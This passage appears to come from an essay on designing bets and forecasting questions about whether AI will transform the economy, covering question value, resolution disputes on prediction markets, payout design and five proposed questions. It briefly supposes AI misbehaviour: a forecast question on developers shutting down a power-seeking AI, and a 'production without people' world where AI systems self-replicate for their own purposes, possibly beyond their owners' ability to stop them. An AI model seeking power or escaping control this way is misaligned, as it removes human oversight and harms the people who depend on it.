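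These questions had the highest average scores among superforecasters:

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.3% |
| AI stops many people from voting, moving or using their money (2030) | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.7% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power (2050) | 1.6% |
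| Best of the popular questions from forecasting sites | 0.3% |

Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 scored nine times higher on average than popular ones from forecasting sites. The ranking within the table is much less reliable. One person's score of 25% accounts for almost nine-tenths of the second question's average, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. Nobody knows yet whether people can predict how they would change their minds, and many of the forecasters at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability.

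The two groups also valued different evidence. A question on whether AI would buy goods and services autonomously ranked last among the 2030 questions for superforecasters but second for the experts. Two people planning a bet should therefore each calculate a question's value, since a question that would change only one person's mind won't resolve much of their disagreement.

The same arithmetic works for economic forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will transform people's lives by 2035. She gives a 10% chance that GDP will jump 15%, which would make her 95% sure of the transformation. Asking about GDP would then remove 18% of her uncertainty on average. A question on consumer surplus might be 25% likely to resolve yes and make her only 80% sure if it did, but it would remove 31% on average. A yes on GDP would be stronger evidence, but a no is much more likely and would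 change her estimate only a little, because GDP can miss so much.

A question also becomes less useful as its answer becomes obvious. The question about deep learning revenue is probably less useful now than it was in 2023, because AI revenue has grown so quickly.

### Who decides the answer

Even a question about a published number needs someone to apply the rules. *Mantic Monday* describes two cases in which a named source caused trouble. The betting site Kalshi settled a market on the size of the Oscars audience using the first figure in the New York Times, although the paper published a higher one the next day. On another site, Polymarket, a market on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the map was changed to show a capture that had not happened. The market resolved yes, the false capture was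 removed from the map, and the institute fired a staff member.

A simple remedy for both problems is to use the figure as it stands a fixed time after publication. Waiting would not have helped in the dispute over whether President Zelensky had worn a "suit", because the parties had the same photographs and disagreed about what the word meant.

Polymarket leaves such disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If nobody objects, the answer stands. Otherwise, the token holders vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals, so few go to a vote. But *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) warns that a few large holders can influence the vote.

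*Mantic Monday* describes one vote that clearly went wrong. Traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States pushed for a yes while Polymarket's staff were away. Two minutes before voting closed, an employee announced that the answer should be no, saw that it was too late, and switched to yes. The final vote was 99% for yes.

AI models could act as judges too. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The best model agreed with the token holders 90% of the time and the worst 71%. The token holders may have been wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy. None of the four models tested on predicting disputes from the rules alone could do so reliably. The best was right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that unexpected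 events cause most disputes. That is plausible, but the models may have been bad at spotting loose wording.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence on accuracy. A human expert checked 100 questions that the paper's AI system had resolved and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and the other two were questions the system should have annulled. The expert annulled three questions in all because the data were unavailable, in one case because of a US government shutdown. Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions. The questions the AI system resolved all closed within about three months of being written, and the risk of losing a data source is presumably much higher over nine years.

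A resolution council is a panel of experts who agree in advance to judge questions that no published figure can settle. They might decide whether AI could teach a class as well as a teacher when no school has tried it, or whether a new benchmark is as hard as the one it replaced. This makes many more questions possible, but forecasters have to predict the council's opinion as well as the event.

| What decides | Dispute it prevents | Dispute it creates |
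|---|---|---|
| One official series | Which evidence counts | Whether a flawed or altered figure should stand |
| A series with a fallback | What to do when publication stops | Whether a change of method is large enough to trigger the fallback |
| A named judge | Whether a technicality should defeat the purpose of the bet | Whether the judge is biased, and who takes over if the judge dies |
| A panel | Whether one person's bias decided the result | Who appoints the members |
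| A bundle of questions | Whether one bad measure should decide everything | What a mixed result means |

If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority will be right 97% of the time. But real judges make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of one AI model as judges. The two with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on about 100. A panel of economists who all trained together may add little to the opinion of one of them.

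Judges can also be hard to appoint late, because each side will by then know which candidates favour it. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* leave the choice of arbiter for later. The parties could instead each name one person now and have those two choose a third. Some of McCaslin and colleagues' questions name a judge and a substitute. One, for example, depends on the opinion of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, or of a panel that Olah nominates.

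Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky, and ruling against himself would leave him $6,000 worse off than ruling in his own favour. His public reputation is probably worth more than that, and a single judge prevents endless argument over what "conceptually" means. The arrangement would be much riskier at the $240,000 that MacAskill's side could win. Caplan also named three backup adjudicators, but they take over only if a party dies or becomes incapacitated, and by then the money is no longer at stake. Letting them hear an appeal from Karnofsky would remove most of the conflict of interest.

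### Paying the winner

Both of these bets adjust the stakes for consumer prices. If prices rise by 3% a year until early 2034 and MacAskill's side loses, it will owe about $75,000 instead of $60,000. The adjustment preserves what the money can buy if the price index is accurate. If AI halved the true cost of living and the index showed no change, the winner's money would buy twice as much as the parties intended.

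Indexing doesn't preserve the money's value to the winner. Someone who already has everything she wants gains little from another $1,000, and someone who is dead gains nothing. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls the second problem "Dead people can't get paid".

This changes the odds at which a bet makes sense. Suppose the side betting on AI risks $1 to win $4, and write m for the value of a dollar if that side wins, relative to its value if it loses. The side breaks even when its probability of winning is

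1 ÷ (1 + 4m)

If doubling a person's spending halves the value of an extra dollar, the results are:

| The winner's situation if AI transforms the economy | m | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| No richer than otherwise | 1 | 20% |
| 15% richer | 0.87 | 22% |
| Four times richer | 0.25 | 50% |
| Ten times richer | 0.1 | 71% |
| Dead | 0 | None is high enough |

The distortion affects both sides. If transformation would make everyone ten times richer, a person who thought it 60% likely would still do better by betting against it. Taking the sceptical side of such a bet is therefore weak evidence of scepticism. The effect on MacAskill's bet is small if the economy has grown by only 15% when the bet settles, but larger if the parties expect much more growth to follow. His winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, where a dollar might be worth more than usual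 in such a year, or nothing if it came too late.

A catastrophe short of extinction would instead lower Karnofsky's break-even probability. If world output halved and a dollar became twice as valuable, it would fall from 17% to 9%. But he would have to collect the money from Caplan in a ruined economy, and the stakes are void if either man has died.

Holding the stakes in shares, as Barnett and his opponents do, can make up for money being worth less to a richer winner. If the winner is ten times richer and the shares have also risen tenfold, the two effects cancel and the break-even probability returns to 20%. If the shares have only tripled, the break-even probability is 45%. Shares might lag in this way because the profits go to companies outside the fund or a government taxes them away. The terms need to name the fund, say who keeps the dividends, and say what happens if the fund closes.

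Another solution is to pay the AI side first. Moll could give MacAskill's charity $40,000 today, and MacAskill would repay $50,000 plus interest in 2034 unless the jump in GDP had happened. The gains and losses would match the existing bet, but the charity would get the money while money still matters. Moll would take on the risk that MacAskill has spent everything and can't repay.

The 2026 bet has no escrow, so payment depends on each person's honour and reputation. It consists of three separate bets between pairs of people, and Ho alone would owe $200,000. If a loser had a one-in-four chance of not paying, a promised $4 would be worth only $3, and the break-even probability would rise to 25%. Escrow removes that risk but ties up money for years. Keeping the escrow in an index fund would reduce that cost but expose both sides to the stock market.

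### Five questions

The rigorous questions that matter most may take decades to resolve, which is why *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a portfolio of questions. The following five questions cover 2027 to 2035. Before betting any money, the parties choose three panel members and two alternates, none of whom has a stake in the outcome. The panel applies the fallbacks by majority vote and voids any question it can't resolve by the end of 2037.

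1. **Real GDP.** The answer is yes if US real GDP per person, BEA series A939RX, is at least 15% higher in some quarter from 2027 to 2035 than in every quarter up to the same one a year earlier. Only humans count as people. BEA's third estimate for the quarter supplies both figures, and later revisions don't matter. If BEA drops the series, the panel divides real GDP by the Census Bureau's population estimate. If BEA stops publishing GDP, the panel uses the IMF's annual figures.

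2. **AI price at fixed performance.** In early 2027 the panel collects 200 jobs that American households paid professionals to do in 2026, such as preparing a tax return or planning a kitchen, and keeps them secret. The answer is yes if, in October 2035, AI can do at least 180 of them as well as the professionals did, for at most 1% of the original fee each. Judges compare the work without knowing who did it. A price counts only if any household could have paid it throughout the previous six months. The panel corrects marking errors for 60 days, after which the result is final. If the testing company closes, another uses the same jobs and marking guide. If a change in the law makes a job meaningless, the panel drops it and requires 90% of the rest.

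3. **Consumer surplus.** In October 2035 a survey company offers $500 to each of 5,000 randomly chosen American adults for giving up all AI tools for a month. It adjusts the sum for consumer prices since March 2026 and carries out one in 50 of the accepted offers. The answer is yes if at least half refuse. People who don't use AI count as accepting. The wording, sampling and weighting stay exactly as in a trial in 2027. The first published result stands unless someone finds an arithmetic error within 60 days. If the company closes, another follows the same script, and the question is void if fewer than 3,000 people have answered by June 2036.

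4. **Working hours and income.** The answer is "neither" unless Americans aged 25 to 54 average at most 3.1 hours of work a day in the 2035 American Time Use Survey, a third less than in 2025. If they do, it is "leisure" when two further conditions hold, and "lost work" otherwise. The group's median household income, including government payments and adjusted for consumer prices, must be no lower than in 2025, and the share who have no job but want one must be no higher. The Census Bureau's annual income survey and the monthly household survey supply these figures. The first published figures for 2035 decide. If the diaries stop, the panel looks for the same one-third fall in hours per person in the monthly survey.

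5. **Energy use.** The answer is yes if world primary energy consumption in any year from 2027 to 2035 is at least 50% above the 2026 level, according to the Energy Institute's annual review. Both figures come from the first edition that covers the later year, so a new accounting method applies to both. If the review ends, the panel uses the International Energy Agency's figures in the same way.

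Unlike MacAskill's bet, the GDP question never resolves before the third estimate, so later revisions can't help only one side. The energy question has a lower threshold than Barnett's condition of 30% growth in a year. Growth of 10% a year for five years would never meet his condition but would raise consumption by 61%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would add only about 20% by 2035.

AI prices have fallen so fast that the second question could easily resolve yes without a transformation. It is useful mainly alongside the third, which measures whether people value what has become cheap. With 5,000 answers, the third question has a sampling margin of only about 1.4 points, but a company can't easily check that someone has avoided AI for a month. People who plan to cheat will accept the $500, which makes a yes harder to reach. Rising incomes make a yes easier to reach, because someone four times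 richer may refuse $500 without valuing AI any more than before.

### Four worlds

The value of these questions depends on whether their answers differ between futures that matter. Imagine four:

- **Visible growth:** AI and robots make far more of what people buy, and GDP shows it.
- **Cheap abundance:** AI tutors, doctors and lawyers cost almost nothing. People live much better and work less, but spending on these services collapses and GDP stays flat.
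- **Investment boom:** Companies build data centres, power stations and robot factories on a huge scale, but households get little from them.
- **Production without people:** AI systems mine, build and copy themselves for their own purposes. No human buys or uses the output, and statisticians leave it out of GDP.

With invented but plausible figures for each, the questions resolve as follows:

| Question | Visible growth | Cheap abundance | Investment boom | Production without people |
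|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in GDP per person | 18%: yes | 3%: no | 16%: yes | 2%: no |
| Jobs AI does for 1% of the fee | 190: yes | 195: yes | 110: no | 120: no |
| Adults who refuse $500 | 65%: yes | 60%: yes | 20%: no | 20%: no |
| Daily working hours | 4.4: neither | 2.9, income steady, no more people wanting jobs: leisure | 4.8: neither | 4.5: neither |
| Rise in energy use | 60%: yes | 22%: no | 55%: yes | 150%: yes |

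An investment boom can raise GDP this much even if what gets built turns out to be useless, because GDP counts the spending on a new data centre either way. If investment starts at 16% of GDP and doubles within a year, with no extra imports, the increase alone adds 16% to GDP.

GDP alone can't distinguish visible growth from the investment boom, or cheap abundance from production without people. Adding the surplus question separates all four, but production without people has the same two answers as a world in which nothing has happened. The energy question separates those two, so GDP, surplus and energy are enough in principle. The price question helps check a surprising survey result, and the hours question shows whether people lost their work.

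Counting the yes answers would be a bad way to settle a bet on the whole bundle, because cheap abundance and the investment boom each produce two, although people are much better off in only one of them. Paying out on any single yes would be worse. If each of the five questions independently had a 5% chance of a false yes, there would be a 23% chance of at least one. The parties could instead bet on each question separately, or write down beforehand which patterns of answers count. A bet on whether AI will benefit people might require a yes on both price and surplus, and ignore GDP.

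Some different worlds would still give the same answers to all five questions. If a registered company owned the self-copying machines, BEA might count them as investment, and production without people would give the same answers as the investment boom. If the machines were in space, or no government reported their energy use, the answers could match those of an ordinary decade. Cheap abundance could also be confused with a world in which people refuse $500 to go without AI because schools and employers have made life without it impossible, not because it has improved their lives. WhatsApp users similarly refused payment to give up the app when all their friends were on it. If people in that world also worked less, a question on life satisfaction might be the only way to distinguish it from cheap abundance.

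No threshold on output or energy would distinguish the investment boom from company-owned machines that serve nobody. To tell them apart, a resolution council would have to judge whether the owners could still stop the machines or sell what they make.
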